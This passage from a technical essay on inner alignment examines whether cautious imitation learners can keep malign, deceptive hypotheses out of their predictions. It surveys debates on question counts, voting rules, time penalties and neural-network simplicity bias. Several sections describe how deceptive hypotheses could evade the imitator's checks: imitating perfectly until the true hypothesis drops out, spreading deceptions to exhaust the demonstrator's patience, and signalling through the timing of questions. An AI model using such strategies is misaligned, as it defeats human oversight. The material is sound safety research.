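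Such a limit might be as loose as the one for the restaurants, but a simplicity prior is a separate reason to expect a great many questions. For any step $t$, some program copies the leading hypothesis until $t$ and then predicts a different action with certainty. It needs only about $\log_2 t$ extra bits to specify $t$, plus a small overhead. Data from before $t$ can't distinguish this program from the leading hypothesis, as with the twins in the proof about optimisers. If $\alpha$ is below $2^{-10^{12}}$, the imitator keeps such a program for every step anyone could reach, so it has to ask at every step.

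Christiano made a similar point in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the imitator. (Inner alignment is the problem of stopping a learner from finding hypotheses with harmful aims of their own.) Suppose a deterministic person will make $N$ decisions, and the imitator has $N$ equally likely hypotheses about her, only one of which is true. On one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis wrongly implies that the correct action would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell these two kinds of decision apart, so it must ask about all $N$. The number of questions is therefore the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's prior weight. Christiano thought that weight was probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a human.

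Cohen agreed that this could happen but thought it preposterous as a description of the real world. If the first thing the imitator observes is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the true one will have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates a constant fraction of them, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. The paper suggests training on many of the demonstrator's actions before the imitator starts to act, and using the resulting weights as a new prior. The true hypothesis would then have a much higher weight, and $\alpha$ could be higher too.

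But even the logarithm is large for a brain. If every yes-or-no answer halved the weight of the competing hypotheses, overcoming $10^{12}$ bits would take $10^{12}$ answers, or more than 30,000 years at one per second. Christiano also pointed out that if the argument relies on this early period of fast elimination, the theorem needs to cover it.

### Kosoy's voting rule

Kosoy replied to Christiano's example with a rule under which the number of questions depends mainly on how the malign hypotheses compare with the true one. She simplified the problem to two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one action with certainty. She assumed that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that the malign hypotheses have a total of at most $\epsilon$.

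The imitator first discards every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. At each step, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The imitator then does one of three things:

- It outputs 0 if $p_0>p_1+\epsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1.
- It outputs 1 if $p_1>p_0+\epsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0.
- Otherwise it asks the demonstrator and removes every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

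Suppose $\epsilon=0.1$. If the weights are 0.50 for 0 and 0.25 for 1, the imitator outputs 0, because 0 would still have more weight if all the malign hypotheses were removed. If the weights are 0.40 and 0.35, removing them might change which output has more weight, so the imitator asks.

To count the questions, start with the period when the surviving weight is much larger than $\epsilon$. The imitator then asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. After about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ questions, only about $\epsilon$ is left. From then on, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$, and there is room for at most about $\epsilon/\delta$ of these. The total is therefore roughly

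$$\log_2\frac1\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\epsilon=2^{-10}$ and $\delta=2^{-20}$, this comes to $10+1{,}024=1{,}034$ questions. In Christiano's example, a true hypothesis with that weight could require about a million.

Kosoy expected the simplifications to be mostly a technical matter. Christiano accepted the result for deterministic people. He thought a version for people who act partly at random might need on the order of $(\epsilon/\delta)^2$ questions, or about a million in the example, because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting a wrong action. Cohen was less sure the extension would be easy, because a sequence of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum.

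The rule also doesn't ensure accurate imitation. Kosoy assumed that any predictor using a malign-free part of the prior would be safe, and that asking is never less safe than acting. If $\epsilon$ is one in a billion, the imitator outputs 0 when the weights are 0.40 and 0.35, even though it has very little information about the person, and it learns nothing from doing so. For a brain hypothesis of $10^{12}$ bits, $\epsilon$ might have to be close to $2^{-10^{12}}$. While most of the weight survives, the imitator would then ask only at near-perfect ties. Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks in many more cases, so it also protects against ordinary ignorance, but for a brain that could mean asking about everything.

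### How much more weight could malign hypotheses have?

Kosoy's rule is practical only if $\epsilon/\delta$ is fairly small. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is $2^{100}$ or more, and believed that Yudkowsky agreed. Asking $2^{100}$ questions at a thousand a second would take about $4\times10^{19}$ years.

If a hypothesis about a person takes a trillion bits, a difference of 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano thought it would be surprising if the shortest honest hypothesis and the shortest effective malign one were that close in length. Cohen expected the honest one to be shorter, because it leaves out the deception. Christiano answered that a program is sometimes longer than another program that generates and runs it, so the honest hypothesis needn't be shorter. He added that if Cohen were right, choosing the shortest hypothesis would work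 and nobody would need the cautious imitator. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

One question can eliminate a malign hypothesis, even if it has $2^{100}$ times the true hypothesis's weight. When the hypothesis tries to deceive, it disagrees with the others, so the imitator asks and the answer rules it out. The imitator needs a large number of questions only if a large number of hypotheses deceive at different times. Christiano argued that there would be enough of them. If one malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there are around $2^{100}$ ways to add bits to it that still leave it shorter. For these variants to require separate questions, the added bits would have to change *when* they deceive, because one answer can eliminate all the hypotheses that deceive at the same moment.

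Cohen doubted that malign hypotheses would spread out their attempts. Spreading out would help the group by using up the demonstrator's patience, but each hypothesis that tried early would lose its own chance. Some moments are also more valuable than others, so many hypotheses would choose the same ones. Christiano replied that an agent shouldn't choose a moment when it expects others to trigger a question if another moment offers a better chance of success. He thought that with a billion competent malign hypotheses and a budget of a billion questions, the imitator would lose about as much as it would from the billionth-best opportunity for deception.

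This reply assumes that a malign hypothesis can deviate at a time when the imitator won't ask. Cohen's imitator compares the predictions before deciding whether to ask, so a deviation by a malign hypothesis in the kept set triggers a question if the true hypothesis is also in the set. In Cohen's view, malign hypotheses could succeed only if some of them kept triggering questions, at the expense of their own chances, until the operators gave up and raised $\alpha$.

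Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that the deceptive hypotheses might instead all copy the demonstrator perfectly until the true hypothesis dropped out of the kept set, then deceive at once. Theorem 2 makes this unlikely if $\alpha$ is far below the true hypothesis's prior weight. If operators choose a higher $\alpha$ to reduce the number of questions, the true hypothesis may never be in the set, and the deceptive hypotheses could then deceive from the start.

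Kosoy at first answered the worry about the ratio differently, reasoning that malign hypotheses could have such a large advantage only if our physics were much easier to describe as part of a simulation run by hostile beings. In that case we would almost certainly be in one, and AI would be a minor problem by comparison. She later withdrew this argument. A malign hypothesis can explain why the learner is at a point where an attack would be worthwhile, which can greatly shorten its bridge rules without making physics simpler.

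### The cost of running many hypotheses and asking questions

Both methods require the imitator to compare many hypotheses at every step. Christiano expected efficient learners to run just one hypothesis most of the time. Such a learner would have to run about $\epsilon/\delta$ hypotheses to use Kosoy's rule, so even a ratio of 1,000 would multiply the computation for each prediction by about 1,000. If a brain model takes $10^{15}$ operations per second, the learner would need about $10^{18}$ operations per second.

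Kosoy thought efficient learners could still consider several plausible hypotheses. A malign reasoner does this, since it understands both its own situation and the world it hopes to influence. Christiano replied that nobody knows how to write an algorithm for such a learner. The reasoner may also have an easier task, because it can consider a few possibilities, whereas the imitator must search widely enough to include the true one.

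In a separate debate about the method, Cohen argued that requiring the top hypotheses to agree is no slower than ideal Bayesian learning with only the best one. Finding the best hypothesis already involves comparing it with the others, he reasoned, so the imitator only has to keep the runners-up. His critic replied that practical learners save computation by skipping that comparison.

The critic also worried about what happens if no hypothesis is exactly true. Suppose the imitator is learning about a woman called Sally. A harmless hypothesis includes her opinions about flowers, while a malign one includes her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to her, the harmless hypothesis loses weight and may drop out of the set, leaving only malign ones. Cohen replied that there should be both harmless and malign hypotheses that include each piece of information, so their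 relative weight still decides the outcome. This works if the imitator searches every hypothesis of reasonable length, but a learner that generates only a few could easily miss the harmless hypothesis that includes Sally's opinions about butter.

Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are the need for a true hypothesis in the prior and the choice of $\alpha$. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid certain bad events if the best approximation in its prior gave those events low probability, but they haven't proved it.

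Asking for help also has risks. A person can't safely take over driving a car with half a second's notice. Cohen suggested warning the demonstrator several steps ahead, though this would cause some false alarms. A malign hypothesis can also send a signal through the timing of its disagreements, which determines when the learner asks a question. Cohen considered this signal very small, because picking one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, and the demonstrator's answer then eliminates the hypothesis. His critic still objected to giving a hostile reasoner any means of influencing people. Christiano worried that many cautious systems might all stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting was itself dangerous.

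### Penalising running time

A prior that penalises slow hypotheses more heavily might make malign ones less likely to have the highest posterior weight. The usual argument is that deception takes extra computation. An honest program only has to do the task, while a deceptive one must also compute what its overseer can see and when to act. If two programs do the task equally well, the faster one should therefore be the honest one.

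In the 2022 discussion, one participant doubted that a simple reasoner could run on little enough compute, which also bears on the choice of prior. Gradient descent, a method used to train neural networks, is very short to describe but slow to run. A prior based mainly on description length, unlike one based mainly on running time, would favour a hypothesis that contains its own learning process. The participant argued only that running time might better predict when such hypotheses take over, and did not recommend a penalty.

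Kosoy wasn't optimistic that a penalty would work. She expected the reasoner's extra computation to be small, so she thought only an extreme penalty would exclude the reasoner. Such a penalty could make learning infeasible and might make the learner worse at generalising to new situations.

The penalty on running time might have to be extreme. Suppose the agentic hypothesis leads the brain hypothesis by $10^{11}$ bits and takes twice as long to run. To cancel the lead, the penalty would have to be $10^{11}$ bits for every doubling of running time. A crude model of the person that runs a million times faster than the brain hypothesis, a difference of about 20 doublings, would then gain an extra advantage of about $2\times10^{12}$ bits over it. That is twice the length of a brain description of $10^{12}$ bits. And if the agent can predict the person with less computation than it takes to emulate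 her brain, the penalty favours the agent.

Hubinger has also challenged the idea that the fastest program must be harmless. He sketched a proof that if deception is possible on some task in a broad class, one can construct a task for which the smallest circuit is deceptive. The fastest way to solve a varied set of tasks may be to search for a suitable program for each, and the program the search finds needn't be the fastest.

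Christiano analysed this kind of delegation by counting bits. Suppose a prior penalizes a program by one bit for each bit of its length and one bit each time its running time *quadruples*. A 1,000-bit program that runs for $2^{2000}$ steps then has a penalty of $1{,}000+1{,}000=2{,}000$ bits. A short program could instead search for it by trying candidates in order, treating each extra bit of length as equivalent to a doubling of running time. The search would take about $2^{3000}$ steps, for a penalty of 1,500 bits plus a negligible amount for its own length. The prior therefore gives the search more weight than the program it finds.

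If the prior instead adds a one-bit penalty per *doubling* of running time, both get a penalty of 3,000 bits, so brute-force search has no advantage. A clever search still might have one. If it could find a fast 1,000-bit program in only $2^{500}$ steps, its penalty would be 500 bits, half that of writing the program directly. Christiano concluded that the best available search methods determine how heavily a prior must penalize running time before delegation loses its advantage. He noted that even one bit per doubling is a mild penalty, since it penalizes running $2^{100}$ times longer only as much as adding 100 bits to the program.

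### Random automata as bridge rules

Kosoy suggested another change to the prior after accepting that malign hypotheses could have shorter bridge rules. She would generate each hypothesis in two parts. The first is a program drawn from a simplicity prior, which describes the physics of a world and may take a very long time to run. The second is a *finite automaton*, which supplies the bridge rules. It reads the program's output one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states.

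One generates the automaton by drawing its number of states from a distribution that allows very large numbers, then filling in its transition table at random. The resulting bridge rules take little computation to run but may take many bits to describe. Kosoy thought that since every hypothesis is allowed long bridge rules, a malign one should no longer gain much by having shorter ones. She hoped to prove that two agents in the same universe, with this prior and roughly the same information, would reach similar beliefs.

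Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a problem with "giant" universes. A very short program can run every possible program in turn, a few steps at a time. If the prior doesn't penalize complexity in the bridge rules, those rules can pick out whichever computation predicts the data, and the description of physics becomes irrelevant.

Kosoy answered that it isn't free. To select a program of $n$ bits, the automaton needs a particular arrangement of at least about $n$ states. If a random automaton has $m$ states in total, the chance that it contains the arrangement is roughly

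$$\frac{m!}{(m-n)!}\,m^{-2n}\approx m^{-n}.$$

For $n=50$ and $m=1{,}000{,}000$, this is about $2^{-1000}$, whereas writing the program directly takes only 50 bits. A hypothesis that moved its physics into the bridge rules would therefore lose most of its weight.

The same calculation is a reason to doubt how much the new prior would help. If each state that the bridge rules need takes about $\log_2 m$ bits, a malign hypothesis that needs fewer states than an honest one seems to keep or even increase its advantage. The theorem Kosoy hopes for would have to rule this out, and the discussion contains no proof of it.

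Christiano was also uneasy about trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker could exploit any remaining mistake. Kosoy thought most mistakes would be harmless. If a prior is biased towards a certain kind of universe, the beings it favours would tend to come from such universes and share the bias. They would aim their attacks at similar universes, which would make them less competitive in ours.

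The automaton prior would help more against Christiano's beings in other universes than in imitating a brain. The simplicity prior generates physics that may take far too long to run, so a bounded imitator would still need a limit on computation. Bridge rules also matter much less when the brain takes at least billions of bits to specify. In a later discussion, Kosoy argued that infra-Bayesian physicalism would remove separate bridge rules, so there would be nothing that malign hypotheses could explain better than the true one. The other participant thought this might not bring the weights of the malign and true hypotheses close enough for an imitator that asks questions. That participant estimated that such methods stop working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, a lead of about 30 bits.

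### Learning what an inner reasoner would learn

Christiano expected that, in the long run, the outer learner would have to learn directly whatever an inner reasoner would have learned. For example, suppose a short hypothesis amounts to "search for a fast program with this property, then run it". The outer learner could represent the claim that such a program exists and search for it itself, which would give it the useful program without a separate reasoner.

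Christiano applied the same principle to malign hypotheses in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If beings inside a hypothesis notice that some decisions matter more than others and concentrate on those, the imitator should notice this too and adjust its own beliefs. It wouldn't need a perfect prior if it could discover improvements as well as any reasoner it might contain. He thought a learner without this ability would be in trouble for other reasons anyway.

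Kosoy argued that such a learner should exist. To make a false prediction on purpose, a malign reasoner must know that the prediction is false and that another answer is more likely. An algorithm with the same knowledge could therefore recognise the doubt and ask the demonstrator. She concluded that a learning process powerful enough to produce the malign reasoner should also be able to produce an algorithm that asks.

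Hubinger disagreed. He argued that almost any simple goal would lead a deceptive reasoner to predict well while it waited, but the helpful version needs the particular goal of predicting accurately and asking when unsure, which may take many more bits to specify. Kosoy replied that the goal needn't be complicated, because a short formula could reward accurate predictions and give nothing for asking. She also said she had many ideas for building such a learner but was nowhere near a solution.

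## Do trained neural networks learn as if they had such a prior?

Kosoy's 2022 argument assumes that transformers learn roughly as a Bayesian with a bounded simplicity prior would. For this to be true, a network with random parameters must be far more likely to compute a simple rule than a complex one, and training must move the network towards the rules that Bayesian updating favours. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for small networks, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

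### From network parameters to programs

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. Suppose a neuron has ten incoming parameters and one outgoing parameter, each stored in 8 bits. If the outgoing parameter is zero, the neuron has no effect, so the incoming ones can take any of $2^{80}$ combinations. A function that needs exact values for all eleven parameters is computed by only one combination. If every setting is equally likely at the start, the function that doesn't use the neuron gets $2^{80}$ times as much prior weight, even though nobody built in a preference for simplicity.

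Bushnaq's *Proof idea*, a sketch from February 2025, applies this to whole programs. A transformer that takes its own output as input can act as a small general-purpose computer. Some of its parameters implement an interpreter, and others store a program for it to run. A short program leaves much of the storage unused, and the unused parameters can take almost any value. Bayesian learning over the parameters would then amount to induction over programs with limits on length, running time and memory, which is close to what Kosoy assumed.

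In the comments on the sketch, Bushnaq gave a provisional bound on the learner's extra loss. If each parameter has $f$ bits, the interpreter takes $I$ parameters, and storing one bit of program takes $c$ parameters, a program of $K$ bits costs roughly

$$f\,(I+cK)\ \text{bits}.$$

In Bushnaq's construction, $c$ grows in proportion to the width of the network's internal state. If $f=8$ and $c=1{,}000$, each extra bit of program could add up to 8,000 bits to the penalty, compared with one bit under an ordinary simplicity prior. Bushnaq called the construction "stupidly inefficient" and hoped to reduce $c$ to about 1. The network may also have ways to compute the same predictions that incur a smaller penalty than running a program on an interpreter.

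### Which step is unproved?

Bushnaq's later post for Goodfire AI derives the bounds for induction over programs and a similar bound for Bayesian learning over network parameters. Let $V$ be the volume of all parameter settings in a uniform prior. Let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of the settings whose log-probabilities stay within $\varepsilon$ of a particular good predictor's on every possible input. After $n$ predictions, the learner's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most

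$$n\varepsilon+\log_2\frac{V}{V_\varepsilon}.$$

If one setting in $2^{1000}$ matches the predictor to within 0.001 bits per prediction, the extra loss over a million predictions is at most 2,000 bits. Like the earlier bounds, this one holds even if the inputs change.

The unproved step is that short programs occupy large volumes. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary parametrised functions, such as a family of polynomials. He initially thought it would hold for any architecture that can simulate a general-purpose computer. But the proof for transformers was harder than he expected, and he no longer assumes that this ability is enough.

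A commenter on the original sketch doubted the connection for another reason. The finite error bound works for any prior over a countable set, so description complexity normally appears in the bound only because someone chooses a prior based on it. With continuous parameters, the leading term in the error depends instead on the *learning coefficient*, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly correct parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Bushnaq answered that the architecture itself creates the preference for short programs. The two mostly agreed in the end, treating description complexity as an upper bound on the learning coefficient and not an estimate of it.

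Kosoy's argument requires the brain hypothesis to have a low weight and a compact reasoner to have a higher one. The low weight is easier to establish. At most $2^m$ functions can have a prior weight of $2^{-m}$ or more, since the weights add up to one. Given the architecture, about $m$ bits are therefore enough to specify any one of these functions. So a brain that takes $10^{12}$ bits to describe by any method must have a weight close to $2^{-10^{12}}$ or lower, apart from the bits needed to describe the architecture. A brain with a short description that takes too long to run could still have a larger weight.

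Whether a compact reasoner gets a high weight depends on the unproved step and on how efficiently the network can store and run the reasoner. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that the reasoner's weight is high.

### Small parameters and short programs

Training usually includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. (The "weights" in this name are the network's parameters, not the weights of hypotheses.) Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects this to description complexity for transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited working memory. If parameters are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$, the smallest total size of the parameters that compute a function $f$ satisfies

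$$\min\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)},$$

where $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, each raised to the power $p$, and $K(f)$ is the description complexity of $f$. The ratio of the two sides tends to one as $K(f)$ grows.

The logarithm appears because the positions of the non-zero parameters also carry information. Specifying one position among $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the placement of each non-zero parameter can encode about that many bits. For a function of $10^{12}$ bits, the formula gives about 25 billion parameters of the smallest non-zero size, though the terms it omits may still be large at that scale.

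This supports the view that weight decay penalises complexity, but the theorem covers only the best possible network, and Musat doesn't analyse whether training finds it. He also considers networks of increasing size with independently drawn parameters. As the size grows, either almost none of the networks have small parameters overall, or almost all never output anything. So a preference for short programs at the optimum doesn't imply that drawing parameters at random gives a simplicity prior over all programs.

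### Random networks and trained networks

Smaller experiments do find a simplicity bias in random networks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes one with Boolean functions, which map yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. The researchers drew the parameters of a fully connected network at random and recorded which function the network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The result depended little on the distribution used to draw the parameters.

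The paper questions how much this evidence shows. Every predictor favours hypotheses that are short in *some* language, so a simplicity bias alone is unremarkable. Lempel-Ziv compression detects repeated patterns, whereas Kosoy's argument depends on the relative lengths of a brain model and a goal-directed reasoner. A bias towards repetitive Boolean functions doesn't determine which of the two a transformer would favour.

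*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) directly compared random networks with trained ones. The networks classified images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten categories, and every parameter was either $+1$ or $-1$. If all parameter settings are equally likely a priori, a random network that classifies every training image correctly is a draw from the Bayesian posterior. Such networks are too rare to find by guessing, so the researchers used a random walk that avoids accuracies it has visited often. This let them estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

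The table shows results for the smallest of the three architectures, which has 75,958 parameters. "Random" refers to the most common test accuracy among networks that make no training errors.

| Images | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
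| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 30 examples, gradient descent found networks about twice as accurate as a typical draw from the posterior. The gap in accuracy was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for every architecture and both image sets, although it rose slightly between 300 and 600 for one architecture on the digits. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate.

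These results partly support the Bayesian picture. The random networks' test accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the prior does favour useful functions. But gradient descent clearly added a further bias. A full Bayesian mixture would average the predictions of all the networks that fit the training data, and might do better than a typical one. The experiment doesn't measure how close gradient descent comes to that mixture, and it used networks much smaller than any language model.

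### Simple rules that training misses

Gradient descent sometimes fails to find a rule that a Bayesian would learn quickly. Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, and the label records whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on every subset rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets with each example, so after 110 examples the expected number of wrong subsets left is about 0.001.

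Gradient descent relies on partial success, but in parity learning, a guess that gets one bit of the subset wrong matches the labels only half the time, the same as a random guess. In a discussion of Bushnaq's slides, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant pointed out that simple linear algebra solves this problem while networks struggle. Bushnaq didn't count this against his view, which allows that people or advanced AI systems can find things network training can't. His *Proof idea* describes training as only a low-compute approximation of Bayesian learning and gives parity as an exception.

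The failure depends on the data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites Daniely and Malach (2020), who showed that gradient descent can learn such rules when some input strings are more common than others. The paper also describes recent work in which transformers had such an extreme bias towards simplicity that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn. A Bayesian with the true rule in its prior would eventually learn it despite the noise.

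The paper also cites a result that is hard to reconcile with Bayesian learning. Charton and Kempe (2024) found that, for a fixed amount of training on algorithmic tasks, transformers can learn faster and perform better with repeated examples from a small data set than with fresh examples from a large one. When the rule being learned is fixed and deterministic, a repeated example provides no new evidence, so an ideal Bayesian would always prefer a new one.

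Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to make the preference for simplicity explicit. They studied *description-length objectives*, which add the bits needed to specify a network to the bits needed to specify the data given that network. They proved that under some objectives of this kind for transformers, the best network compresses any data set as well as any competing scheme of the same type, up to a constant, as the limits on time and memory grow. One of these objectives is suitable for ordinary gradient-based training.

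They tested it on strings of zeros and ones, where the transformer had to determine whether the number of ones was odd. They also built a simple solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer parameters. The last column gives accuracy in a test of whether the solution extends to longer strings.

| Starting point | Objective | Bits to specify the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy beyond training lengths |
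|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Predict the answers | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Training from a random start reached a solution about 3,200 times as long as the hand-built one. The short solution scored much better on the objective, but the optimiser didn't find it. In a smaller network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the adjustable prior over parameter values, which had collapsed into a single broad cluster, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones.

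### Following one network instead of many hypotheses

A Bayesian imitator keeps every hypothesis that has positive weight, however small, and gives more weight to those that predict well. Gradient descent keeps one setting of the parameters and changes it slightly to reduce the loss on recent examples. The result can depend on the starting point and the order of the data. If training never comes near a setting that models the demonstrator's brain, that model can't gain weight from later evidence, because the learner has no record of it.

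The same limitation applies to agentic hypotheses. Gradient descent needs a path of changes that improve the predictions. A compact reasoner might have far more prior weight than a brain model and still be hard to reach if a partial reasoner predicts no better than none. So comparing prior weights, as Kosoy's argument does, isn't enough to predict which hypothesis a trained network will implement.

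Ordinary training also leaves a single network with no weighted alternatives to compare, whereas Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator keeps several hypotheses and asks for help when the main ones disagree. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) stresses that two networks can perform equally well on the training data, compute their answers in essentially different ways, and then generalise differently. It concludes that standard testing can't adequately assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. Training several networks from different starting points would provide some alternatives, but they could all miss the same hypothesis.

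However, a single trained network can do something like Bayesian inference as it reads. Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 512 symbols from an eight-symbol alphabet. A random table set the probability of each symbol given the previous one, and the transformer saw only part of the table. The best strategy was to use the visible probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The trained transformer's loss matched the lowest loss this strategy could achieve. Although gradient descent trained only one network, that network learned to update its predictions from the evidence in each new sequence.

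An imitator trained on many people could similarly infer who is writing from the first few paragraphs, without changing its parameters. It would choose among the models of people it had already learned in training.

### How much can a bounded learner extract?

Finzi and colleagues ran that experiment to study *epiplexity*, their measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they consider every program $P$ that can predict the data within the limit. They choose the one with the smallest total of its own length and its expected log-loss:

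$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac1{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length of the chosen program. The remaining log-loss counts as randomness for this observer.

Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their quicker method adds up the gap between the training loss and its final value over all training tokens. If a model's loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 2 bits per token over a billion tokens, the total is half a billion bits. A slower, more rigorous method encodes a training run explicitly and typically gives an estimate several times smaller.

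They first applied this to simple grids of cells, in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The transformer had to predict the result of 48 updates. For rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, the loss fell quickly and epiplexity was low. For rule 30, which looks random, the transformer made no progress, so epiplexity was also low. For rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high.

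All three rules have very short descriptions. The network trained on rule 54 learned much more than the rule because it couldn't run all the updates, and the best alternative was to learn how the patterns move. Similarly, if a bounded imitator of a person can't run the process that produces her behaviour, the best predictor it can run might be longer than a description of that process.

An imitator may also have to make inferences that the demonstrator doesn't make. Finzi and colleagues use the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work backwards from the clues. Similarly, if the travel agent has privately decided to send every client to seafood restaurants this week, the imitator has to infer a plan that she already knows.

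### Does regularisation penalise complexity or running time?

In the 2022 discussion with Kosoy, one participant expected running time to be a better predictor than description length of which learning algorithms would emerge inside a network. The participant reasoned that there are few ways to get better answers from extra complexity without using much more computation.

Another participant replied that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for running faster. Regularisation during training, such as weight decay, works much more like a complexity penalty. Algorithms too slow to fit in the network are excluded. Among those that fit, any apparent preference for speed would come from the preference for circuits that use fewer parameters. This cutoff would matter more if good solutions were rare and only just fitted, but the participant thought they were common.

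The two kinds of penalty can be hard to separate in a network that doesn't repeat its layers. Suppose a solution applies a 1,000-bit rule 48 times. A network that loops can store the rule once and count the repetitions, but a network without loops may need 48 copies, or 48,000 bits, so additional steps add complexity. *Proof idea* suggests that complexity is closer to program length in recurrent networks and closer to circuit size in networks without loops. In Shaw and colleagues' analysis, too, the description-length bound gains a term that grows with the time limit if layers don't share parameters.

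Finzi and colleagues showed this effect in epiplexity experiments with rule 54, comparing a transformer that predicted the final state directly with one that could write out the intermediate states. With little computation, the direct predictor did better and learned increasingly complicated regularities. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the other transformer suddenly did better and its epiplexity dropped, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

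So the participant who emphasised speed has the stronger argument when a transformer must answer in one pass, because a long computation takes up layers. The complexity penalty better describes a model that can write out its reasoning before answering, since the model can reuse the same parameters at every step. This might make compact, slow reasoners easier to represent, though it wouldn't by itself give them goals.

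### What language models show about imitation

Christiano thought that the language models of 2022 solved problems mainly by imitating people who solve problems. He saw weak evidence that this would continue in the close link between language and the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He thought that, without a further argument, even odds were reasonable on whether misaligned inner optimisers would appear before or after superhuman behaviour.

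Kosoy didn't dispute his description of those models, which she thought were probably still below her threshold. Their agreement about the systems of 2022 didn't settle what would happen in more capable ones.

In the experiment with hidden probabilities, the transformer learned to estimate the missing probabilities because better predictions required it, although the program that generated the sequences never did so. This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce problem-solving that the source of the data doesn't perform. The result supports only a small part of Kosoy's argument, because estimating probabilities from a sequence is far simpler than reasoning about brains, and nothing in it suggests an aim beyond the next prediction.

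In a harder version, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 grid and trained a transformer to predict the state four updates later. The computation needed for training to converge grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which is consistent with the transformer testing every possible starting state against the cells revealed so far. So even when a task requires a difficult inference, a network of practical size may not learn to make it.

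They also trained transformers on records of chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the records gave the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the transformer had to work out moves that could have led there. The second version had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two transformers solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one given final positions first was significantly better at judging which side had the advantage. Both had learned from the same moves, so what a network learns from a record of behaviour depends on what it is trained to predict, as well as on the players.

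Current frontier models are harder to interpret as evidence about imitation, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for correct answers can learn methods that no person would use. If such a model plans well, this neither refutes Christiano's reading of models trained only to predict text nor confirms Kosoy's mechanism. In her mechanism, agentic hypotheses gain weight by predicting people better, whereas reinforcement learning can reward planning directly.

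A cleaner test would use a model that has had no reinforcement learning and problems whose solutions don't appear in its training text. Researchers could measure how often the model solves the problems when imitating an expert's written reasoning, and how often it correctly predicts a continuation that depends on the solution. If stronger models improved mainly on the second task, this would count against Christiano's reading, though it would leave open whether they had acquired aims of their own.
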